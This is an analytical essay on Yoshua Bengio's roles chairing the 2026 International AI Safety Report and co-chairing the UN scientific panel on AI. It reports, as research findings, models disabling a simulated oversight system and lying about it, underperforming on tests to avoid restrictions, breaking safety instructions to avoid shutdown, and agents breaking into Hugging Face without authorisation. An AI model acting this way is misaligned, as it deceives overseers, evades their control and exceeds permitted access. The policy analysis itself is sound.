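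A Key Update could not have fully replaced the o3 note, because a group needs more time than the few weeks Bengio had before publication. The 2026 edition has no Chair's note. It opens with a page of key developments, which is part of the collective text. Bengio again wrote in his own voice in a foreword, saying that working with so many experts had left him "hopeful".

### A narrower scope

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. Bengio had promised in 2024 to cover that gap more fully. They added a section on human autonomy, including people's dependence on chatbots for thinking and companionship, and another on how society can withstand harm from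 AI.

In his foreword, Bengio wrote that the change followed "extensive consultation", but did not say with whom. He thought rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and he wanted to complement the UN's new scientific panel, which would cover broader subjects. The International AI Safety Report also pointed out that the Bletchley Declaration had singled out risks at the frontier of AI. Britain's original commission had been just as narrow, so Bengio could fairly claim to be returning to it.

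Still, the rules leave the scope to the Chair, and this was probably the most consequential framing decision in any edition. The pages on loss of control fell from about ten to eight, but their share of the pages on risks rose from roughly a tenth to 15%. Someone who read only this edition would get a picture of AI risk closer to Bengio's, even if every sentence in it were balanced. Campaigners had worried in 2024 that extreme risks would crowd out discrimination, and the 2026 report had no section on bias.

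Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who works on technology and social values, was one of the report's advisers. She said in New Delhi that she had stayed involved because the report was "attentive to a broader set of risks" than catastrophes. She meant its sections on systemic risks, such as job losses and manipulation.

The team changed too. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the previous editions, advised Bengio during the planning phase and then became consultants. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French institute Inria took over as lead writers. This separated the report somewhat from Bengio's campaigning, since Mindermann had helped write the policy paper in Science. But the new writers included people from Forethought and Apollo Research, two organisations that work mainly on the dangers of very advanced AI. The sceptics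 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stayed on. OpenAI appears among the company reviewers for the first time, while Zhipu, the only Chinese developer to review the 2025 edition, no longer does.

Bengio and colleagues also improved their account of the evidence dilemma. In 2025 they had written that an early measure might turn out to be useless. Now they recognized that such a mistake could last, warning that acting too early could "lead to entrenching ineffective interventions". They considered it plausible that AI progress would slow down or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. To make these possibilities more concrete, they used scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

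### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

The 2026 report describes two camps of experts on loss of control, down from three in Bengio's 2025 report. Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, while others "view them as sufficiently likely that they merit attention". The new edition has no separate category for experts who think loss of control is likely, and it no longer calls the likelihood "modest", a word that was hard to justify. It describes the danger as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

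This wording is more cautious than in 2025 and further from Bengio's published views. The sources are also better balanced. The 2025 section mentioned sceptics without citing any, while the new one cites four works for the view that catastrophe is implausible and six for the opposite view. It also explains the sceptics' reasoning that AI may never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The new section leaves out the passage about the 2023 statement on extinction, so it no longer matters that the report didn't mention Bengio had signed it. But it also leaves out the reassuring comparison with computer viruses.

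The argument still requires an AI system to have abilities that could defeat human control and a tendency to use them harmfully, but it now adds a third condition, an environment that gives the system the opportunity. A customer service chatbot and an agent that manages cloud computers might run on the same model, but only the agent could rent a new machine and copy itself there. People can therefore partly control the danger through the access and permissions they grant.

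The evidence about the first two conditions had grown stronger. In one laboratory study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about having done so. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, which made good results before release less reassuring.

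Bengio and colleagues noted that the models in these experiments usually failed in basic ways or were caught, and that agents at the time could not operate independently for long enough to escape human control. They concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of people losing control, and that there was still too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour would get worse. They had lacked a reason to sound more worried when they changed "low" to "modest". The experiments gave them one, but they sounded only a little more worried than in 2025.

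The section also contains a passage in which Bengio had a direct interest. Among possible remedies, the report mentions research on separating prediction from agency to create "non-agentic AI systems that are trustworthy by design", which could then help to oversee less trustworthy agents. This describes LawZero's Scientist AI, although the passage names neither the laboratory nor its system. The passage is only two sentences long, appears in a list with several rival methods, and doesn't claim that the approach works better than they do, which counts against the suspicion that Bengio used the report to promote his laboratory. But the report calls the field of AI control "nascent" and attaches no such warning to the idea behind Scientist AI, which was at least as unproven.

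### The missing American nominee

The 2026 contributor list names 29 countries with a nominee on the Panel, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 2025 list had the same 29 countries and the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a page on Bengio's website, gives the figure as 29 nations. The report itself refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true of the combined total of 32, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries.

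The United States had not withdrawn immediately after Paris. On 4 July 2025 the official list of Bengio's Panel still included an American, Commerce Department lawyer Abby Warren. Australia and the Philippines were then the countries without a nominee. In late November the second Key Update still described a Panel of 30 countries, so the American name seems to have disappeared in the last two months or so before publication.

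Bengio confirmed the United States' absence when the report came out, saying that the country had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Under the rules, Panel members give advice but do not approve the text, so there was technically nothing to sign. The American government could only keep its nominee's name off the list. At the IPCC, the same objection could have delayed publication.

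American officials do not seem to have explained the decision, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a reporter who asked about it. The administration may have disliked something in the report, or it may have been leaving international bodies in general, since the United States had also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January. The previous September, Axios (2025) had reported that the administration was keeping its distance from international meetings on AI safety, and quoted Vice President Vance's remark in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Uma Kalkar, who worked on such meetings, told Axios that Americans attended them but not always on behalf of their government.

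A general retreat from international cooperation on AI cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration less than three weeks after the report came out. Unlike the report, the declaration hardly touches on risk, so the administration more likely objected to the report's subject, or to being associated with it, than to international cooperation. Nothing suggests that it objected to Bengio personally.

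Losing the US government's backing had limited practical effect. Many of the report's writers and advisers worked at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text. But the US had more power over those companies than any other government, so if Bengio was trying to build a coalition of governments around the report, he had lost its most important member. There is no sign that he weakened the findings to keep US support.

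### Bengio's own demands

On 22 October 2025, a week after the first Key Update, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The signatories wanted the ban to stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio signed, as did two of his senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

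The proposed ban went much further than SB 1047, which would have let companies build any model they could make reasonably safe. If a government adopted the ban, somebody would have to decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, and the International AI Safety Report would be an obvious place to look. Bengio would then have the final word on a text that could help to end or prolong a ban he had campaigned for. No government had adopted it, so the problem was hypothetical, but it connected his two roles more closely than anything he had done in California.

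At the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio spoke more carefully. He told Pillay that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". His claim about the pace of AI is close to what the report found. He was also making a judgement about who should act, but without saying what they should do, and most chairs of a scientific assessment could say something similar without causing offence.

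In the same interview he argued that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement, as they had with nuclear weapons. Pillay's article labels this as his opinion as a researcher, not as Chair. Bengio did not expect a treaty from New Delhi, but he hoped the meetings there would help governments coordinate informally. The distinction between his two roles was easy to make, and it let readers accept the finding he presented as Chair even if they rejected his case for a treaty.

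### What happened in New Delhi

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword to Bengio's report that mentioned tests of dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments as practical approaches. He wrote that for India and the global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions were ready. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote in another foreword that the New Delhi summit would showcase the report.

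The summit's declaration does not mention the report. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers access to computing power, economic growth, security, science, skills and energy, but does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In the part on secure and trusted AI, governments agreed that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important, and they recognised a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Nolan (2026) also mentioned a $200 billion boost in the headline of *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

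As in Paris, diplomats had settled the matter before the delegations met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final version and also leaves out the report. The report had been public for a week by then, so late publication does not explain the omission.

The omission was less pointed than in Paris, where governments had named the UN's scientific panel but not Bengio's report. In New Delhi they named no outside assessment and no earlier summit, and took note only of voluntary projects connected with the New Delhi summit. Daily Sabah counted 86 countries behind the declaration, and the ministry's list later reached 90. They include the United States, Britain, China and 27 of the 29 countries with a nominee on the Panel, all but Nigeria and Turkey. A text that so many governments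 could endorse was unlikely to say much about loss of control.

Delegates could hear about the report at a one-hour session on the morning of 20 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Although the title mentions ministers, the panel included only one, Josephine Teo of Singapore. Most of the speakers had helped to produce the report. Nelson and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, were senior advisers to it, and Adam Beaumont ran the AI Security Institute, which hosted its Secretariat.

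Teo came closest to using the report's findings. She compared Singapore's interest in AI safety with its interest in aircraft, which it does not build but has to keep safe because millions of people pass through its airport. She agreed with Bengio that systems of several interacting agents would feature prominently in Singapore's updated priorities for safety research. She also described a law requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified, but Singapore had passed it the year before. Beaumont said he was watching cybersecurity risk most closely, and that his institute was studying what would happen when models combined hacking skills with more autonomy. None of this shows that a finding changed a government's decision, though a minister did discuss one in detail.

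Bengio also gave one of his clearest public accounts of how an opinionated scientist can chair an assessment. He said scientists should put only claims they are sure of into an official text, because policymakers should not act on false ones. "Each of us can be personally biased, right? I am", he told the audience. He thought the answer was a group whose members could catch one another letting bias into the text. This is close to Pielke's case for committees. But under Bengio's rules, he could overrule the group even after it pointed out his bias, so the safeguard depended on his willingness to listen.

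According to Digital Watch's summary, he also proposed adding "policy options" as a step between the evidence and the decision. Scientists would describe possible courses of action and their likely consequences without choosing one. In Pielke's terms, this would turn a report that mostly answers factual questions into the work of an honest broker, and it would fill the gap that Ciarán Seoighe had complained about in 2024. It would also make the choice of chair more sensitive, because somebody would have to decide whether to include a ban on superintelligence and how to describe its drawbacks, and Bengio had already called for such a ban.

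Later in the session, an audience member asked about national sovereignty over AI. Bengio replied that countries needed partnerships and international agreements, with ways to verify compliance. The summary doesn't indicate that he distinguished this view from the report's findings, as Pillay's article had done less than three weeks earlier. Nelson, another contributor, praised the report for leaving policy to governments, then said that some kind of regulation "needs to happen". Like Bengio, she evidently found it hard to discuss the evidence without saying what should follow from it.

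Outside the summit, some governments promoted the report, as they were meant to under the rules. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a web page about it, which was updated in June 2026. The page lists the country's Panel member, Liming Zhu, and the Australian organisations that commented on drafts.

### No announced successor

Britain had promised to host the Secretariat until a permanent international home was found, and it was still the host when the 2026 edition came out, according to PR Newswire. Bengio's last documented term as Chair ended on 31 March 2026, and the Mila contract was estimated to end the same day. In New Delhi he had said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", which could mean chairing another edition or helping someone else chair one.

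By early December 2026 there seemed to have been no public announcement of a third edition, a renewed term for Bengio or a new chair, though work may be going on in private. By contrast, when the first edition was published in January 2025, the British government announced the same day that Bengio would stay on as chair, and planning for the second edition began the following month.

The UN's scientific panel, which has Bengio as one of its two co-chairs, is a possible successor. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That report's subjects include the environment and human rights, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report had mostly left to others. But Bengio had narrowed the Safety Report so that the two would complement each other, which suggests he expected both to continue.

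Nelson said in New Delhi that Bengio and his colleagues had "created a new institution". It had produced two full editions, an interim report and two updates in less than two years, and it had survived changes of government in London and Washington. It had not yet had to replace its Chair, and the published rules include no procedure for choosing a new one. A Chair from outside Mila would probably need a new arrangement for employing the writers.

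## Co-chairing the UN scientific panel while calling for binding rules

On 3 March 2026, four weeks before Bengio's last documented term as Chair of the International AI Safety Report ended, the 40 members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI elected him co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The role was similar but gave him much less power. He had not chosen the other members and could not overrule them on his own. He kept campaigning, and by September he was asking the UN Security Council for licences.

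### How the panel works

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Its members summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, and can add briefs on single subjects. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss what to do about AI. They must not prescribe policy, and their work excludes military uses.

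UN officials advertised the posts for about five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations. No more than two members can share a nationality. All 40 came through the open call, so Bengio must have applied or let someone put his name forward. Nobody has shown that he did either for the British post.

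Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The United Nations does not mention publishing these declarations, but it lists Bengio's position at LawZero beside his name. Members also promise not to take instructions about their work from any government or other source, but this does not stop them from putting pressure on governments.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, so the members could not have elected Bengio as sole chair, regardless of their views on his campaigning.

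| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the chair | The British government | The 40 members, who elect two co-chairs |
| Who chooses the authors | The Chair | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who has the last word | The Chair | The panel, by "broad consensus" |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
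| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | No review or approval |
| Company employees | Kept out at first, later allowed to comment | Can be members |

The last row matters because the members write the report. According to CTV News, they include a research director at Google DeepMind and a Microsoft scientist. Both serve in a personal capacity, as Bengio does, but they have a stronger position than any company had in the International AI Safety Report.

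The UN panel's rules are vaguer about disagreement. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The founding resolution left the rules of procedure open, so it is unclear how members settle an argument over a word like "likely". The preliminary report also has no section for differing views, so it does not record the objections of members who lost an argument. Ireland's nominee, by contrast, could put his complaints about Bengio's interim report on the record in 2024.

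The credits are also incomplete. Mila wrote that several members of its community had contributed to the preliminary report, but readers cannot tell who they were or what they did. The panel named its 40 members, its rapporteurs and its editing staff, giving only a country for each member and a UN body for everyone else.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than a week before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half.

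The UN panel's report gives much more space to benefits than any edition of the International AI Safety Report. For example, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved the sight of thousands because clinics were ready to treat them. The panel also described an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. While practising mathematics, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. But the pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later test. The panel would have had less reason to include the tutoring system if its report had covered only risks, and a government deciding whether to allow AI in schools needs both results.

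The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave the example of novices misusing AI in fields including cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In laboratory tests, some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

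The panel was less careful about loss of control than Bengio and his colleagues had been five months earlier. The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes experts who find the scenarios implausible, explains their reasons and cites their work. The UN panel, which is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus, wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and did not mention that some experts doubt it. Its main paragraph on loss of control cites no research. Elsewhere, the panel wrote that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped, citing only *Corrigibility*, which Soares and colleagues published in 2015, years before the systems the panel was discussing existed.

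The panel also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control was not on the list. The most likely explanation is that the panel was rushed. Its members had a few weeks to cover seven broad fields, and they gave loss of control little space.

### Acting under uncertainty

The UN panel adopted the "evidence dilemma" from Bengio's International AI Safety Report, citing the 2026 edition. Its version leaves out that edition's warning that acting too early could entrench ineffective measures.

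Under the heading "Acting under uncertainty", the panel argued that governing without full knowledge is normal but that AI is different because its abilities are outpacing regulation, a few companies and countries build the most advanced systems, agents can act without supervision, and "mistakes are not always reversible". The panel thought that most of the necessary policy instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. A sceptic of regulation could reasonably object that whether governments need these instruments is also an open question.

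The panel also came closer to recommending policy than one would expect from its mandate. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that agents are a change that "demands action". It called a UN-based forum for talks between companies, governments and scientists "one promising option". Its firmest advice, in the chapter on human rights and democracy, was that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from policing individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them. This is Ressa's subject rather than Bengio's, and she called it the report's strongest directional claim and credited other women on the panel for it.

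### The co-chairs at the launch

Bengio's statement in the United Nations (2026) press release stays fairly close to the report. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. The panel had written only that there is no guarantee AI agents will follow instructions, and had discussed catastrophe separately, so he combined two findings into a more frightening one. His claim is also modest, since science cannot guarantee that about many technologies. He asked policymakers to understand AI systems but did not say what to do about them, and he did not mention AI's benefits.

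Ressa went further than Bengio in the same release and sounded more like a campaigner than he did. She said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are "too high". How much risk is too much depends on values as well as evidence, and the panel had no mandate to decide that.

At the press conference that day, journalists repeatedly asked for recommendations. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio had called for something similar many times, but he replied that "our role is not to make recommendations", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. He said recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

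Bengio gave the fullest reason when an AFP reporter asked whether the panel was repeating the mistake of climate scientists, who had described the problem for decades while governments did little. He distinguished truth from preferences and said that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He mentioned the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries, and said people who had seen it had advised the UN panel to keep a clean separation. But he thought scientists should also take part in policy debates, and said he and Ressa were both very active in them "outside of the UN".

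He mostly kept to this at the press conference. When a reporter asked about the urgency of the moment, he stressed that AI could either plateau or accelerate rapidly, and called himself agnostic about which would happen. He was less neutral when he added that "we don't have the regulation" for the faster path, because that assumes regulation is what societies lack. At one point Ressa separated her own views from her role more clearly, telling reporters she was "speaking not as a panel chair" before suggesting that citizens should act if governments did not.

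She was less accurate about the report itself, which she called "the floor of our concern" and the minimum that all 40 members agreed on. Under the panel's disclaimer, members did not have to endorse every point.

### Bengio's campaigning in office

On 15 September Bengio told AFP that AI was an international challenge, "a bit like nuclear weapons". In the agency's story, which RTL Today published as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called for the world to govern AI through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He wanted every company, particularly the American companies that dominate the industry, to comply with future restrictions. AFP introduced him as a Montreal professor, a Turing Award winner and the founder of LawZero, but not as co-chair of the UN panel.

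Since the preliminary report, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without authorisation in July. Bengio, who in earlier years had relied mostly on laboratory tests, could now point to an actual incident. The break-in makes his warning harder to dismiss as science fiction, though one incident does not show that humanity is "losing control".

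Bengio was much more specific at the Security Council on 23 September. According to the text he published, he told the council that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and then safe to deploy. They would also have to report every security incident and carry liability insurance. He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy, and to make AI "safe by design, guaranteed by international agreements".

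Most of this had already appeared in his 2023 Senate testimony and his 2024 policy paper in Science. The ban on systems that could cause large-scale harm was stricter than anything in SB 1047, the California bill he had supported. He called the dangers "real and imminent" but conceded that the future was "uncertain and debated".

The published text does not make clear in what capacity he was speaking. He did not mention the UN panel or claim that its 40 members agreed with him, but he also did not say that he was speaking only for himself. Members of the council would presumably have known that he co-chaired a UN body on the same subject. He was doing policy work in one of the UN's main chambers, although twelve weeks earlier, in July, he had described that work as taking place outside the UN.

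He also told the council that he was working toward AI that remains under human control, without naming LawZero. Canada and Germany had announced their award to the laboratory a week earlier. Germany is also one of four donors the UN panel thanked in its preliminary report, along with Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. There is no sign that Germany's two payments were connected, but they give Bengio another reason to specify which organisation he is representing.

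In October Bengio signed an open letter with more than 400 members of the scientific community. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests and to keep a record of failures, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), a BetaKit story. Companies would report every such failure to the body, and the reports would eventually become public. As the story describes it, the body would have less power than the licensing authority Bengio had asked for three weeks earlier, although the headline calls it a regulator. It would be closer to the organisations that collect reports of near misses in aviation.

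Bengio does not seem to have led this effort. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that "we drafted this letter" after talking to people in AI and computer security. BetaKit introduced Bengio as a Turing Award winner and the founder of LawZero and Mila. In November he was still warning the public, in an interview that CBS News headlined *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

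### Objections from the United States and others

The United States objected to the panel before Bengio became co-chair. It had let the General Assembly create the panel by consensus, but in February it opposed the appointment of the members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that a vote was held.

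Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* quoted Lauren Lovelace of the US mission calling the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". The United States also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent and refused to cede authority over AI, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The transparency complaint had some basis, because the UN explained its criteria but didn't make clear how it narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40. The claim of overreach is weaker, since the panel can't make or enforce rules.

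The American objections were to the institution, not to Bengio, who was one of the 40 candidates and whose views were well known. They would have been the same with a less outspoken scientist in his place. In September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", so it is hard to see how any co-chair could have both reported the evidence and satisfied the US government.

Despite the American refusal, the UN panel kept two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, because its members do not represent their governments. The International AI Safety Report had no US nominee after the United States dropped out.

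Other governments were more receptive to Bengio's proposals, though for their own reasons. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would invite the largest AI companies to talks about pacing the development of frontier AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports. Solomon made the suggestion about a week after Bengio's speech, but there is no evidence that he got the idea from Bengio.

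Some critics wanted more from the panel. The best example is the AFP reporter's comparison with climate science. If decades of careful description did not get governments to cut emissions, a panel that only describes AI could fail in the same way. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to make the political choices. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij also sees the panel and the Dialogue as most useful together, but notes that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

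### What sharing the chair changes

The UN panel's text was no milder on loss of control, Bengio's main subject, even though he shared the chair and was one of 40 members, without the final say. It left out sceptics of loss of control, while the 2026 International AI Safety Report, over which he had sole authority, presented their views fairly. This counts against the suspicion that his power over the Safety Report made it alarming. If anything, the Safety Report's longer process and larger group of specialists seem to have done more for balance than the UN panel's second chair did.

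Bengio may still have influenced the UN text by persuading people. He was the panel's best-known expert on the subject, and other members had little time to check the literature themselves. The panel cited his 2026 report at least seven times. It also compared AI with medicines and aircraft, as he had done for years, to explain what independent safety testing might look like. It wrote that laws on liability and oversight should ensure that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm", which is close to what he demanded from the Security Council in September. But these ideas are common among people who work on AI safety, and the panel has not published drafts that would show who proposed them.

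A second chair is also a weak check on advocacy if she is an advocate herself. Ressa has campaigned for years against technology companies that spread disinformation, and the panel's most direct advice is on that subject. There is no evidence that she wrote that advice or pushed it through. Still, two co-chairs with different causes might each leave the other's chapters alone, and the report would then be slanted toward both causes. A co-chair with no cause of her own would have been a better check, though perhaps less able to attract readers to the report.

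Neither co-chair picked the panel's other 38 members, which is its best protection against the charge that its findings are Bengio's opinions. A government making that charge would have to explain why people from Russia, China, India and the United States had put their names to the findings. The charge would be easier to make against the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio appointed its writers.

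That protects the panel's text better than its reputation, which also depends on what the co-chairs say between reports. The panel's next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, which will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. De Mooij explains that the diplomats running that meeting must also find "common understandings" among governments on their AI priorities. If Bengio presents the evidence there, many delegates will already know which rules he wants them to adopt.
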